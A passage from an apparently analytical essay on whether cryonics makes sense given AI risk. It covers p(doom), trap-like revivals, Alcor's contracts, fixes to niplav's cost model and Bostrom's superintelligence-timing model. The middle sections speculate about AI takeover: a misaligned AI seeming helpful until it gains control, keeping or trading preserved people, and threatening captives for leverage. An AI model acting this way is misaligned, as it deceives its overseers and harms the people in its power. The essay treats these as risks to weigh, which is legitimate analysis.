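His remaining reasons concern other people. Signing up sets an example, makes cryonics seem more normal, and helps lower the price through economies of scale. Harms says his own decision inspired people he cares about to join. But those people mostly gain their own chance of revival, which extinction would also eliminate. He also thinks wider use of preservation would reduce the pressure to build AI quickly. If he is right, it would lower p itself, but this is a much larger claim than any about a single client.

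### What if the catastrophe isn't extinction?

Multiplying by 1 − p is right only if p is the chance of extinction. Many people's p(doom) also includes outcomes that leave survivors. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median AI expert said 12% and the median superforecaster said 2.1%, which is four to six times their estimates for extinction. Someone with a p(doom) of 20%, half from extinction and half from a permanent loss of human control, should take only 10% off the value of cryonics for extinction, and then separately consider what would happen to patients if humans lost control.

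A war or an engineered pandemic could leave most of the world's people alive and still destroy a cryonics storage facility. A couple of months without nitrogen deliveries could destroy the conventional patients, while chemically fixed patients could probably outlast the interruption. For catastrophes of this kind, the choice of preservation method may matter more than p.

If AI takes permanent control but leaves people alive, the flasks may survive because the AI would have no reason to destroy them. Harms suggests that patients might even have some chance in a takeover that kills everyone else. Each preserved brain holds information that exists nowhere else, and an AI civilisation might keep it to study history or evolved minds, much as a rich person would keep a great-grandmother's notes rather than burn them for fuel. Storage would take almost none of such a civilisation's resources.

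He also describes a stranger possibility, which others had raised before him. Suppose an AI that cares only about accumulating bitcoin takes over the Earth and later meets an alien civilisation too powerful to conquer. If the aliens are kind and want to meet humans, they might offer the AI matter and energy in exchange for the patients. An AI that foresaw this trade would have a reason to keep the patients in storage, and people revived by kind aliens might live well.

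Harms says he doesn't put much hope in these stories, and there are good reasons not to. The AI would have to value the information in the preserved brains, yet keep the brains instead of scanning them and throwing them away. It could also scan living people before killing them, and their brains would be in far better condition, so it would have little need for the preserved ones. The trade story also requires aliens who are within reach and want to buy humans.

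Even a small chance would matter to somebody with a very high p, though. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an AI that had killed everyone else would keep the patients and that they would eventually get good lives. If p is 5%, this adds 0.1 percentage points to a 95% chance that humanity survives, a negligible gain. If p is 95%, it adds 1.9 points to a 5% chance, which makes cryonics more than a third more valuable. The people who trust AI least therefore have the most reason to care about this possibility, but they are also the most likely to fear that an AI that kept them would not treat them well.

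## Could revival by a misaligned AI be worse than staying dead?

Besides extinction, the person who asked in October 2025 how cryonics could still make sense worried that it could leave a member worse off than staying dead. As p(doom) rises, any revival is more likely to be by a misaligned AI, which might want to use people for its own purposes, such as trade.

Here p(doom) means the chance that a misaligned AI takes permanent control, whether or not it kills everyone. Suppose that if humans stay in control, a well-preserved patient has a 63% chance of a good revival (the earlier S of 0.9 times R of 0.7). Suppose also that if a misaligned AI takes over, there is a 2% chance that it revives the patient into a life that isn't worth living.

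| Chance of takeover | Chance of a good revival | Chance of a bad revival | Share of revivals that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 32% | 1% | 3% |
| 95% | 3% | 1.9% | 38% |

The chance of a bad revival never exceeds 2%. Its share grows so much mainly because good revivals become rare.

In the formula, V now has to average the value of good and bad revivals, and that average can be negative. If it is, cryonics is a bad choice even when it is free, and better preservation and safer storage make it worse by raising the chance of revival.

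The usual case for cryonics leaves out the possibility that revival could be worse than staying dead. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, Merkle allows for only two outcomes, living and dying. Merkle puts the chance of success after a good preservation at 85% or more, but only "discounting dystopian futures", and suggests that anyone who seriously believes we are all doomed should watch television instead. That may answer someone who expects extinction, but it doesn't help someone who is afraid of what they might wake up to.

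### Waking up with no way out

Ettinger argued that frozen people had nothing to lose. He considered that some might dislike the future, but thought they could then kill themselves or be frozen again. Story objects that they might wake into a "Trap Situation", a life that will never again be worth living and that they cannot end. Some people with late-stage Alzheimer's or untreatable depression are already in such a situation.

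In a 2022 essay, Story describes four ways cryonics could trap a patient. Preservation might damage a patient's brain so badly that they wake with severe dementia, and machines keep them alive for centuries. A patient might be unable to adapt to a society that forbids suicide and can enforce the ban. Researchers might use painful methods to study a patient they consider too valuable to lose. Or a company might upload a patient into a virtual world they find unbearable, and refuse to let them leave because it profits from the residents.

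None of these requires a misaligned AI, and some don't require bad intentions. A ban on suicide, for example, might protect nearly everyone and still trap a patient from another century. So solving alignment would remove only part of the risk.

Story doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and ignores traps for which there is no evidence, such as a simulated universe whose creators punish cryonics members. A botched revival that causes a few minutes of pain before death doesn't count either, since it is hardly worse than no revival. The argument works if there is even one serious trap that a sensible person can't dismiss. Such a trap would show that cryonics carries a risk, but Story accepts that it wouldn't show that cryonics is a bad bet. People are often right to agree to surgery that could leave them paralysed.

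Story also gives little weight to promises by today's cryonics organisations to treat patients well, because the people making them will probably be dead before revival is possible. Short timelines weaken this point, since some of the same staff may still be there if revival takes twenty years. But if an AI has taken control by then, their promises may not matter.

### How rare would a bad revival have to be?

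How long the patient suffers in the virtual world depends on the assumed speed of the simulation. In the essay, the company runs its residents' minds at 1,000 times normal speed for 50 years, so the patient experiences 50,000 years of depression. In Story's 2024 article, the speed is 10,000 times normal, which makes it 500,000 years.

Suppose 99 out of 100 revived patients get 1,000 good years each, the other gets the trap, and a bad year is exactly as bad as a good year is good. The average patient then gains 490 good years if the trap lasts 50,000 years, but loses about 4,000 if it lasts 500,000. Gains and losses balance if one revival in 51 leads to the shorter trap, or one in 501 to the longer one. On the assumptions in the table, cryonics becomes a bad bet when the chance of an AI takeover passes about 39% for the shorter trap, or about 6% for the longer one.

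The length of a good life matters just as much. If patients revived into good lives also live in fast virtual worlds, they might get 50,000 or 500,000 years, and cryonics would be a mistake only if bad revivals were about as common as good ones.

Some people use far bigger numbers. A reader of Nectome's launch post asked whether a 2% chance of suffering "hellishly for a billion years" would make death preferable. It would if the good outcomes were lives of 1,000 years. But a commenter on *I will not sign up for cryonics* thought that a decent chance at 10^34 years of life seemed worth paying for, and a chance like that would far outweigh the risk of a billion bad years. Neither figure is a forecast. In *Cryonics Cost-Benefit Analysis*, niplav leaves out lives of billions or trillions of years so that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit doesn't decide everything. Anyone who does that should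 also leave out equally long periods of suffering.

Even with moderate numbers, people can reasonably disagree about how to weigh misery against happiness, and forecasts about AI can't settle that disagreement. Many would refuse ten good years if they came with a year of torture. If a bad year counts ten times as much as a good one, the 50,000-year trap is as bad as the 500,000-year trap was when they counted equally.

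### Why would an AI revive anyone?

An Alcor member in the October 2025 discussion doubted that a hostile AI would choose preserved people over living ones, because scanning an intact brain would take less work than reconstructing a damaged one.

This reply is convincing for the typical cryonics patient, given the long delays that Harms describes, but less so for a patient whose brain is in excellent condition. Neuroscientists routinely fix brain tissue before imaging it, so a chemically fixed brain is already partly prepared for scanning. The reply also depends on the AI needing only a few people. If the AI wanted as many different human minds as possible, it could use both living and preserved people.

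A stronger reply is that most bad futures contain no revivals, because an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to revive them. A patient would end up in a trap only if the AI kept the brains, wanted conscious people and not just the information in them, and treated those people badly for a long time. If those steps have chances of 10%, 20% and 25%, the chance of all three is 0.5%, a quarter of the figure in the table. Cryonics would then become a bad bet with the 50,000-year trap only if the chance of takeover passed about 72%.

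Trade, the objector's own example, could lead the AI to treat humans well or badly. A buyer who wanted living humans would probably want them healthy, so the AI would have a reason to look after them. But it could also threaten to hurt its captives to get something from anyone who cared about them.

The reply is weaker against bad futures in which humans are in control. A company or dictatorship with obedient AI might find uses for revived people who have no legal rights. Another reader of Nectome's post saw no reason, given where the world is heading, to expect good revivals to be more likely than very bad ones, and recommended qntm's *Lena*, a short story about an uploaded mind, to illustrate the danger. That seems too pessimistic, because relatives and cryonics organisations have a strong reason to revive patients and treat them well, and most people who wanted cheap digital workers could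 find easier sources than cryonics patients.

### Are living people any safer?

Cryonics patients would be in storage during the most dangerous period. The commenter who mentioned 10^34 years argued that by the time anyone revives them, it will already be clear whether humanity has survived and how much control it has kept. They gave a 70% chance that humanity avoids extinction, and a 50% chance that it both survives and keeps enough freedom for somebody to reconstruct the patients. If preservation and storage have a 70% chance of working, the overall chance of revival is about 35%.

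The delay protects patients only if somebody who cares about them decides whether to revive them. A good guardian could leave them preserved if the world had become dangerous. If a hostile AI had won, being revived after the outcome was settled would not protect them. The commenter's figures give a 20% chance that humans survive but lose too much freedom for ordinary revival. If an AI revived patients into traps in a tenth of those cases, bad revivals would be about 4% of all revivals, twice the break-even share for the 50,000-year trap.

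Living people would face the same misaligned AI, and they far outnumber cryonics patients. If it took over in 2037, about 98% of today's 30-year-olds would be alive to face it whether or not they had signed up for cryonics, so cryonics could expose at most another 2% of them. Only about 44% of today's 80-year-olds would still be alive, and cryonics could expose many of the rest. The objection therefore matters most to old people, who otherwise have the most to gain from cryonics.

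The objector answered that living people have some power to respond. If an AI announced that it was going to upload everyone, they could choose to die first, but cryonics patients could not. The Alcor member agreed that patients have much less ability to respond, but didn't think this mattered much. A superintelligence that wanted somebody's mind would have no reason to warn them in time to escape, unless it was bargaining. A person might see a takeover coming and act early, but they would be relying on very uncertain evidence, and would give up every future in which their fear proved wrong.

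I think that's right about a superintelligence that already has full control. Living people have a bigger advantage over cryonics patients when things go wrong slowly, because they can move abroad, go to court, organise, or ask for help. Patients depend on others to do all of this for them.

### Can a member leave instructions?

The Alcor member thought it was normal for members to leave instructions about when and how they want to be revived. Another cryonics member, who had posted a draft of such requests for comment some years earlier, said this was oddly not standard practice. Alcor's *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum* supports the second account. It lets members choose between head and whole-body preservation, decide whether Alcor should preserve them if no brain tissue survives, and name people to contact if their storage is in danger. It has no section for conditions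 on revival or for when Alcor should destroy the remains.

Alcor makes those decisions itself. Its *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement* commits it to trying to revive a patient once it judges in good faith that it can do so satisfactorily and at a practical cost. If Alcor is careful, it might conclude that revival into a dangerous world wouldn't be satisfactory, but the member can't require it to. Under the *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership*, Alcor makes good-faith efforts to follow a member's recorded choices but keeps "sole and absolute discretion". It can also transfer patients to another organisation without guaranteeing that organisation's good faith.

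A letter of instructions could still help a well-meaning reviver. The member who drafted one didn't expect it to stop anybody malicious. They worried that a kind but careless reviver might leave the default password on the router, and that a hacker could then take over the uploaded mind and put it to work. They therefore asked not to be uploaded to software that nobody could inspect. A critic doubted that such a rule would make sense in the future, since people can examine every number in a trained neural network and still not know what it will do. The critic compared the letter to one from a medieval sleeper who insists on holy water and protection from witches. The critic thought it would be better to ask only that the revived person be free to decide their own fate, including whether to go on living. That request addresses the second half of Story's definition of a trap, and it should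 still be understandable in a century.

### Would anyone destroy the patients in time?

Nectome goes further than Alcor and offers to cremate its clients if it is about to lose custody of them, for instance because of a major change of government. Nectome says that if a war or other upheaval destroyed both the company and its money, its last act would be to move the clients who wanted preservation at all costs into permafrost and cremate the others.

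Loss of custody is a sensible trigger for cremating patients because staff can usually see it coming, but it is a poor guide to how the patients will be treated. Cremating CryoSpan's patients when it closed would have been a mistake, because another organisation took them in. A misaligned AI, however, might appear helpful until it had control, and might leave custody unchanged.

False alarms would therefore be a serious problem. Suppose that an AI would revive patients into a trap in 20 out of 1,000 possible futures. Staff recognise the danger in time in half of those, and wrongly see it in 5% of the other 980. Cremation would prevent 10 bad revivals, but would also destroy the patients in 49 futures where there was no trap. If all 49 would have led to good revivals, the instruction makes sense only for someone who thinks a bad revival is at least about five times as bad as a good one is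 good.

Staff would also have to be willing to destroy the patients. The Alcor member would trust a cryonics company to carry out a destruction order only if they personally knew someone there whom they considered competent and who promised to take responsibility. Alcor lists keeping its current patients in storage as its first priority, so destroying them would go against the main purpose of its staff's jobs. An ordinary cremation takes about two hours, so one furnace running day and night would need about three weeks for Alcor's roughly 250 patients. A superintelligence that wanted the patients would surely stop the cremations. Destruction instructions are more likely to work against a slow political collapse or a hostile buyer.

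Canceling while alive is a more reliable safeguard. Someone who accepts the risk today can join now and cancel if the outlook gets worse. To cancel, a member of Alcor must send a registered letter signed by the member and two witnesses, who must state that the member is mentally competent. A lawyer or relative can't send it on the member's behalf, so a member who develops dementia may no longer be able to cancel.

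## What do cost-benefit calculations show when the expected date of a cure changes?

In 2020, niplav published a program that estimates the dollar value of joining Alcor at any age. It assumed a cure for aging in 2080, and joining was well worth the money. In early 2025, niplav changed the date to 2030, and joining became a loss at every age. Nearly all of that loss comes from a mistake in the program. With the mistake fixed, a healthy 30-year-old who expects a cure in 2030 roughly breaks even by joining.

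### What goes into the model?

The program multiplies a member's chance of dying before the cure by several other chances and values, then subtracts the cost of membership. These are the main inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the cure | 2080 | "Somewhat arbitrarily" chosen |
| Chance that a member who dies gets preserved | 90% | A guess |
| Quality of the preservation | About 65% of ideal | Guesses for each leading cause of death |
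| Chance of revival | 5% | Half of a rough average of other people's estimates |
| Years gained | 4,260 | Average of three estimates for people who don't age |
| Value of a year | $50,000 | A common limit on what health insurers will pay for a year of life |
| Price of preservation | $90,000 | Alcor's 2016 price for the head only, outside North America |

At $50,000 per year, 4,260 years of life are worth $213 million, over twenty times the $10 million used earlier for an ordinary life. The program subtracts about half for the chance that humanity goes extinct during those years. A third would be closer, because the years someone lives before an extinction still count. After all the discounts, membership is worth about $3.2 million to a person who dies before the cure.

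The program also compares joining now with joining later. niplav assumes that 5% of the people who intend to join lose interest each year, which lowers the value of joining later. Joining immediately is worth about $850,000 to a 20-year-old and about $3 million to a 40-year-old, who will almost certainly die before 2080.

A separate simulation gives each input a range instead of a single value. For a 20-year-old, the mean result is a gain of $18 million, but the median is a loss of about $100,000. 90% of the results fall between a loss of $2.2 million and a gain of $58 million. The mean is high because a few runs produce extremely long lives. Half of the simulated lives after revival last less than about 1,300 years, but the average is 32,000.

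niplav suggests that the median is negative because the cure often comes first, leaving only the cost of signing up. But a member who lives to see a cure never pays for a preservation. They lose their dues and insurance premiums, which should come to much less than $100,000.

### Why did a 2030 cure produce a loss?

The 2025 rerun gave these results for somebody who was then 30:

- With a cure in 2030, joining was a loss at any age.
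- With a cure in 2040, joining paid only between the ages of 41 and 45, and the gain was under $10,000.
- With a cure in 2050, joining immediately paid, but joining at 43 was best and gained about $45,000.

The program makes the same mistake. It reduces the benefit when the member is unlikely to die before the cure, but always charges the full $90,000 for preservation. In the notation used for the fire-insurance reply, where F is the price of preservation and M is the cost that doesn't depend on risk, the program calculates D × P × S × R × V − F − M when it should calculate D × (P × S × R × V − F) − M. The code leaves out the essay's own assumption that life insurers can allow for the date of a cure, which would make cover very cheap for a young person who expects one soon.

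A 30-year-old has a 0.18% chance of dying within five years, according to the program's death rates. Multiplying that by the chances of preservation and revival and by the value of the extra years gives about $17,500. Discounts for poor preservation and later extinction reduce this to $5,900. The program compares this benefit with costs of $90,000 for preservation and about $4,700 in fees. But insurance for the $90,000, priced exactly to a 0.18% risk, would cost only about $165 for the five years.

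This table shows the value of joining at 30, with the original cost and with preservation priced by risk:

| Cure | Chance of dying first | Benefit | Original cost | Original result | Corrected cost | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.18% | $5,900 | $94,700 | −$88,800 | $4,900 | +$1,000 |
| 2040 | 1.0% | $33,400 | $100,000 | −$66,600 | $10,900 | +$22,500 |
| 2050 | 3.5% | $113,000 | $104,300 | +$8,700 | $17,500 | +$95,500 |

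The mistake matters much less if the cure comes in 2080 than if it comes in 2030. A 20-year-old has roughly a 30% chance of dying by 2080, so the program overstates their preservation cost by about $63,000, while the benefit is nearly $1 million. With a cure in 2030, the program's preservation cost for a 30-year-old is about 550 times too high.

The corrected gain of $1,000 is too small to rely on. If the member buys permanent insurance at the rate Hoffman assumed, 0.5% of the payout a year, the premiums total $2,250 over the five years and the gain becomes a loss of about $1,000. Using Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years for a life without aging, instead of 4,260, gives a loss of about $1,900. The gain could also be larger, because the fees include $1,800 for a standby team. niplav assumes that members pay this only in their last ten years of normal life expectancy, so someone who cancels at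 35 would never owe it.

The correction also doesn't make cryonics worthwhile for a sceptic. In one version of the model, revival has a 1% chance and adds only 50 years, and 60% of members who die get preserved. Even if the member is certain to die before a cure, the benefit is at most $15,000, far less than the price of preservation. An early cure reduces the sceptic's loss, because they are less likely to die before it and pay for a preservation that isn't worth its price.

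### Why would anyone join just before the cure?

The 2040 result is strange because the best time to join is apparently the year of the cure itself, when members have almost no time left in which they could die and need preservation.

The cause is a second mistake in the program, which adds the risk that humanity goes extinct before the person joins to the chance of dying before the cure. This counts extinction as a death that cryonics might reverse, and the risk grows the longer someone waits to join. For a person who joins at 45 in 2040, the chance of an ordinary death before the cure is zero, but the program uses 3.5%, the extinction risk accumulated over fifteen years. This turns a certain loss into a gain of about $8,600. For anyone who joins after 2040, the program sets the chance to zero, so the gain disappears.

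Calculating the formula by hand with both mistakes left in gives a gain for joining at ages 41 to 45 and a loss at every other age, exactly as in the rerun. The gain for joining at 43 with a cure in 2050 is about $46,000, close to the reported figure. The same mistake probably explains niplav's advice that young people who fully trust themselves to follow through should wait until their fifties. With that mistake corrected, joining immediately is worth more than waiting.

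With both mistakes fixed, the date of the cure matters much less to the decision. For a 30-year-old, one year of membership costs $525 in dues and about $26 for insurance, and the benefit is worth roughly $900. An earlier cure only reduces the number of years a member would pay for, as in the fire-insurance reply. Whether each year is worth buying depends on the other inputs. With Bostrom's shorter lifespan, each of the first few years would be a small loss.

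### What about accidents?

The program also understates how often young people die. Its death rates follow a Gompertz curve, in which the risk of death starts near zero and grows by a fixed percentage every year. The curve describes aging well, but the program omits the constant that demographers often add for causes of death that have little to do with age, such as accidents. It gives a 30-year-old a yearly risk of about 0.03%, compared with about 0.15% in the American life table.

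The program therefore omits about four-fifths of a 30-year-old's risk of dying. Including the missing deaths raises the chance of dying within five years from 0.18% to about 0.8%. The effect on the benefit depends on how well accident victims can be preserved. niplav estimates the quality of preservation after an accident at 55% of ideal. If that applies to all the missing deaths, the gain from joining, assuming a cure in 2030, rises from $1,000 to about $17,500. But a reader who had worked on investigations of fatal car crashes guessed that only about 10% of victims die later in hospital, where a cryonics team might reach them in time. If the average quality for the missing deaths is only 10%, the gain is about $3,600.

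The average quality of 65% is a poor fit for short timelines. It covers all deaths after joining, most of which happen in old age, so it is nearly the same for someone who joins at 30 as for someone who joins at 70. For someone who joins at 30 and expects to cancel at 35, the relevant average covers only deaths between those ages, which are mostly sudden.

### Should the odds of revival stay the same?

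The rerun kept the chance of revival at 5% even with a cure in 2030, as the program's author acknowledged, although AI advanced enough to produce that cure should also make revival more likely. Doubling the chance to 10% raises the corrected gain for a 2030 cure from $1,000 to about $7,000. At the original cost of $94,700, the chance would have had to be about 80% to break even.

But a cure in 2030 would not mean revival in 2031. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* estimates that human brain emulation could arrive several years after AGI, but probably not within several months. Preparing, slicing and scanning a human brain takes months, as do the tests on mice and the experiments to learn how neurons behave. The essay also estimates that each emulation would need computing power equal to 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (a powerful AI chip), which would cost $20,000 to $80,000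 an hour.

At that price, even an emulation running at five times normal speed would cost $35 million to $140 million per year of experience. In the program, a year of life is worth $50,000, so the cost would have to fall at least 700-fold before an extra year was worth buying. Most patients would probably have to wait well beyond the first successful emulation. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI* suggests that patients might expect rescue closer to 2050 than to 2350, and a date around 2050 seems more sensible for the optimistic case than the early 2030s.

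### Why can't you just average the inputs?

The date of AGI affects the chance of dying before a cure, the length of storage and the odds of revival. A person who is unsure of that date therefore can't average each of these separately and multiply the results.

Suppose two futures are equally likely. In the first, AI advances quickly. A member has a 2% chance of dying before the cure and, if they do, a 30% chance that storage lasts and they are revived. In the second, AI advances slowly, and those chances are 90% and 3%. If preservation always succeeds, cryonics saves the member in 0.6% of cases in the first future and 2.7% in the second, for an average of 1.65%.

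Averaging the two futures first gives a 46% chance of dying and a 16.5% chance of storage and revival. Multiplying these gives 7.6%, more than four times the correct figure. This happens because averaging gives a member who will probably die in the slow future some of the higher revival odds of the fast one.

jefftk avoided this problem in 2011 by estimating each probability on the assumption that everything earlier in the list had already gone right. Applied here, this means asking how likely storage and revival are for a member who has died before a cure. About 98% of such deaths happen in the slow future, so the answer is 3.6%, not 16.5%. Multiplying 46% by 3.6% gives the correct 1.65%. The method is sound, but it is hard to do in one's head, and people may find it easier to work through each future separately.

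Savings can create the same problem. In *Running the numbers*, Colby compares how cheaply different plans reduce the chance of permanent death, and treats stock returns and life expectancy as independent. But if AI drives both, an early cure would probably coincide with very high stock returns, so somebody who plans to pay for preservation out of investments may have the most money when they are least likely to need preservation.

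Averaging first doesn't always make cryonics look too good. In 2023, a pseudonymous author born in 2001 published a simulation called *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*. It assumes a median date of 2034 for AGI and a better chance of human survival the later AGI comes. If humanity survives, aging has an 80% chance of eventually being solved, on average five years after AGI. For the author, it gave these results:

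| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI | 10% |
| Dies because of AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves aging | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before the cure | 1% |
| Lives to see aging solved | 43% |

Cryonics could most clearly help in the 10% of cases where the author dies before AGI and the 1% where death comes between AGI and the cure. The simulation treats death as the end, but a person preserved before AGI would still have to survive its arrival while in storage. Humanity survives AGI in about 61% of the runs in which the author lives to see it. The figure should be higher for runs in which the author dies first, because AGI mostly comes late in those runs and the author thinks late AGI is much safer. Using 61% for all runs would therefore make cryonics look worse than it is on the author's own assumptions.

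### A combined example

The next example applies this to two healthy people, aged 30 and 80, in three possible futures. A cure reaches patients in 2037 in the early future and in 2057 in the late future. In the third, AI causes human extinction around the end of 2031. The death rates come from the life table, and the other inputs are illustrative guesses, mostly carried over from earlier examples.

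P is 13% for the 30-year-old, whose death would probably be sudden, and 25% for the 80-year-old. To keep the example simple, each person's P is the same in every future. S × R is 63% in the early future (0.9 × 0.7), 30% in the late one (0.6 × 0.5), and zero if humanity goes extinct.

| | Early cure | Late cure | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an ordinary death first, age 30 | 2% | 11% | 1% |
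| Chance of an ordinary death first, age 80 | 56% | 99% | 26% |
| Chance that cryonics saves the 30-year-old | 0.16% | 0.43% | 0 |
| Chance that cryonics saves the 80-year-old | 8.8% | 7.4% | 0 |
| Cost for the 30-year-old | $8,900 | $37,700 | $4,450 |
| Cost for the 80-year-old | $135,000 | $229,000 | $63,000 |

As before, the costs are based on Alcor's whole-body prices and insurance priced exactly to the risk. Healthy 80-year-olds may not be able to get insurance at that price, or at all.

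Whether the cure comes early or late makes little difference to the 80-year-old's chance of being revived. An early cure makes them much less likely to need cryonics, but about twice as likely to come back if they do need it. The 30-year-old's chance is more than two and a half times as high with a late cure, because there are twenty more years in which they could die before it arrives.

The next step is to weight the futures by how likely each person thinks they are. Here are three sets of beliefs:

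| Beliefs (early / late / extinction) | Chance of being saved, age 30 | Age 80 | Price per expected revival, age 30 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long timelines (15% / 80% / 5%) | 0.37% | 7.3% | $8.6 million | $2.8 million |
| Short timelines, hopeful (60% / 30% / 10%) | 0.23% | 7.5% | $7.5 million | $2.1 million |
| Short timelines, pessimistic (20% / 20% / 60%) | 0.12% | 3.2% | $10.1 million | $3.4 million |

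When the 30-year-old moves from long timelines to hopeful short ones, their chance of being saved by cryonics falls by more than a third, but the price per expected revival also falls because they expect to pay for fewer years. If a revived life is worth $10 million, joining is worth the price for all three 80-year-olds and two of the three 30-year-olds. The pessimistic 30-year-old is so close to breaking even that a small change in any of the guesses would reverse the result.

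Averaging the inputs first would again give wrong answers. It gives 0.28% for the hopeful 30-year-old, which is about a quarter too high, and 0.08% for the pessimistic one, which is about a third too low. Extinction in 2031 leaves little time for ordinary deaths, so it lowers the average chance of dying before a cure. But someone who does die an ordinary death before a cure is more likely than average to be in a future where humanity survives.

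The safest way to use a calculator such as *Should You Sign Up for Cryonics?* is to run it separately for each possible future, with inputs consistent with that future, and then weight the results by how likely each future is.

In the example, the 30-year-old chooses now between joining until the cure and never joining, but they could also buy ten years of cover and then decide again. Those ten years have the same risk of death and cost the same $8,900 in both futures. Because revival is more likely in the early one, the cost per expected revival is about $5.4 million with an early cure and $11.4 million with a late one. Someone who becomes more confident of an early cure therefore has less reason to buy cover for life but more reason to buy it for the next ten years. If only the early future had a risk of extinction, a risk of about 52% would cancel its cost advantage.

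## Does cryonics weaken the case for building superintelligence quickly?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from aging and diseases that superintelligence might cure. Some people conclude that society should build it as fast as possible and accept a risk of catastrophe to save those lives. Cryonics might weaken this argument, because if dying people could be preserved, fewer lives would be lost by taking a slower and safer approach.

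### Superintelligence as risky surgery

The most careful argument for haste is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people alive today.

In the simplest version, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. (Global life expectancy is about 73, and the median age is a little over 30.) With it, everyone gets the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect to live another 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everybody at once. Launching then gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is better for life expectancy if

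**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%**

This threshold depends on the size of the prize. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33%.

When a reader objected to the 97% figure, Bostrom replied that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading. The calculation shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and it leaves out much that matters, including how people feel about risking their lives.

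Other readers objected to the person-affecting view itself. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend the view as a complete ethics, only as part of a more plausible mixture of views. In 2003 he had argued that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. People who give weight to future generations therefore already have a strong reason to wait, so the cryonics argument matters most to those who care mainly about people alive now.

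### How long is it worth waiting?

Choosing only between launching now and never launching leaves out the most sensible option, launching later when AI is safer. In Bostrom's next model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, which gives the same average remaining life of 40 years. Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in that risk outweighs the deaths during the wait.

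If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait before launch is 9.4 years. The wait is shorter if safety research goes very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, even with a starting risk of 50%.

Bostrom then adds three complications, one at a time. Discounting counts each future year of life for 3% less than the year before, simply because it is further away. Next, life after a successful launch becomes twice as good as life now. The last addition is risk aversion, which makes the thousandth extra year worth less to a person than the tenth. With safety research cutting the risk by a tenth each year, the best waits are:

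| What the model includes | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 95% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| Discounting as well | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| And a better life afterwards | None | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting has a larger effect on the original threshold. Applying the 3% rate to the choice between launching now and never launching lowers the threshold from 97% to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. Bostrom notes that even an infinitely good future wouldn't always justify an immediate launch, because waiting can improve the chance of reaching it. At the same discount rate, with the risk falling by a tenth each year, waiting is better whenever the current risk is above about 34%.

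In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can test the real system. The best plan is often then to reach AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

The constant death rate is a weak point in these models. If 2.5% of eight billion people died each year, that would be 200 million deaths, but the 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The world's population is fairly young, so most of the deaths come later. Starting the death rate at 0.8% and raising it by 3.5% each year keeps the average remaining life at 40 years, but far fewer people die during a short delay. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to eight years.

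Caring about future people also lengthens the wait. One reader reran the simple model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With the same 20% starting risk, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months.

Bostrom states that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and trying to delay it could backfire. A ban might push the work into secret military programmes or become permanent. Hardware might also keep improving during a pause, so AI could advance explosively once the pause ends.

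### Preservation instead of haste

In August 2026 the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston published the essay *Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction*. According to the Cryonics Society's summary, he argues that society would feel less pressure to rush dangerous AI if dying people had a plausible way to reach future medicine. Zeleznikow-Johnston has also written a book in favour of preservation and led the survey of neuroscientists described earlier, so he is well informed but not neutral.

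The essay accepts much of the case for building superintelligence quickly. If AI could cure most diseases, getting the cures a year earlier would save about 60 million people. But a large gamble on superintelligence looks reasonable only because the alternative is near-certain death. Someone sure of still being around in fifty years, whenever superintelligence arrived, would have much less reason to take that gamble.

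Zeleznikow-Johnston also finds it odd to expect superintelligence to have almost unlimited power over biology and yet assume that it couldn't save a well-preserved brain. He thinks reading such a brain looks easier than reversing aging in a living body. This is a fair challenge to people who expect that much from AI but dismiss cryonics, as long as the brain is in fact well preserved.

The argument supports delaying superintelligence more strongly than never building it. If revival needs superintelligence, a permanent ban would leave cryonics patients in storage forever.

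### How far does the threshold fall?

Neither Bostrom nor Zeleznikow-Johnston calculates how much preservation would change the 97%, but it is easy to extend the formula. Suppose that without a launch, everyone still lives their 40 years, is preserved at death, and has a chance c of being revived for the same 1,400 years. Not launching is then worth 40 + 1,400c years, and the threshold becomes

**x < 1 − (40 + 1,400c)/1,400**

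If c is 25%, the threshold is about 72%. Each percentage point of c takes one point off it.

The calculation assumes that nearly everyone is preserved. If c is 25% for people who are preserved and zero for everyone else, the average threshold depends on how many people that is:

| Share of dying people who are preserved | Average chance of revival | Highest risk at which launching raises life expectancy |
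|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25% | 72% |
| Half | 12.5% | 85% |
| One in ten | 2.5% | 95% |
| One in a hundred | 0.25% | 97% |

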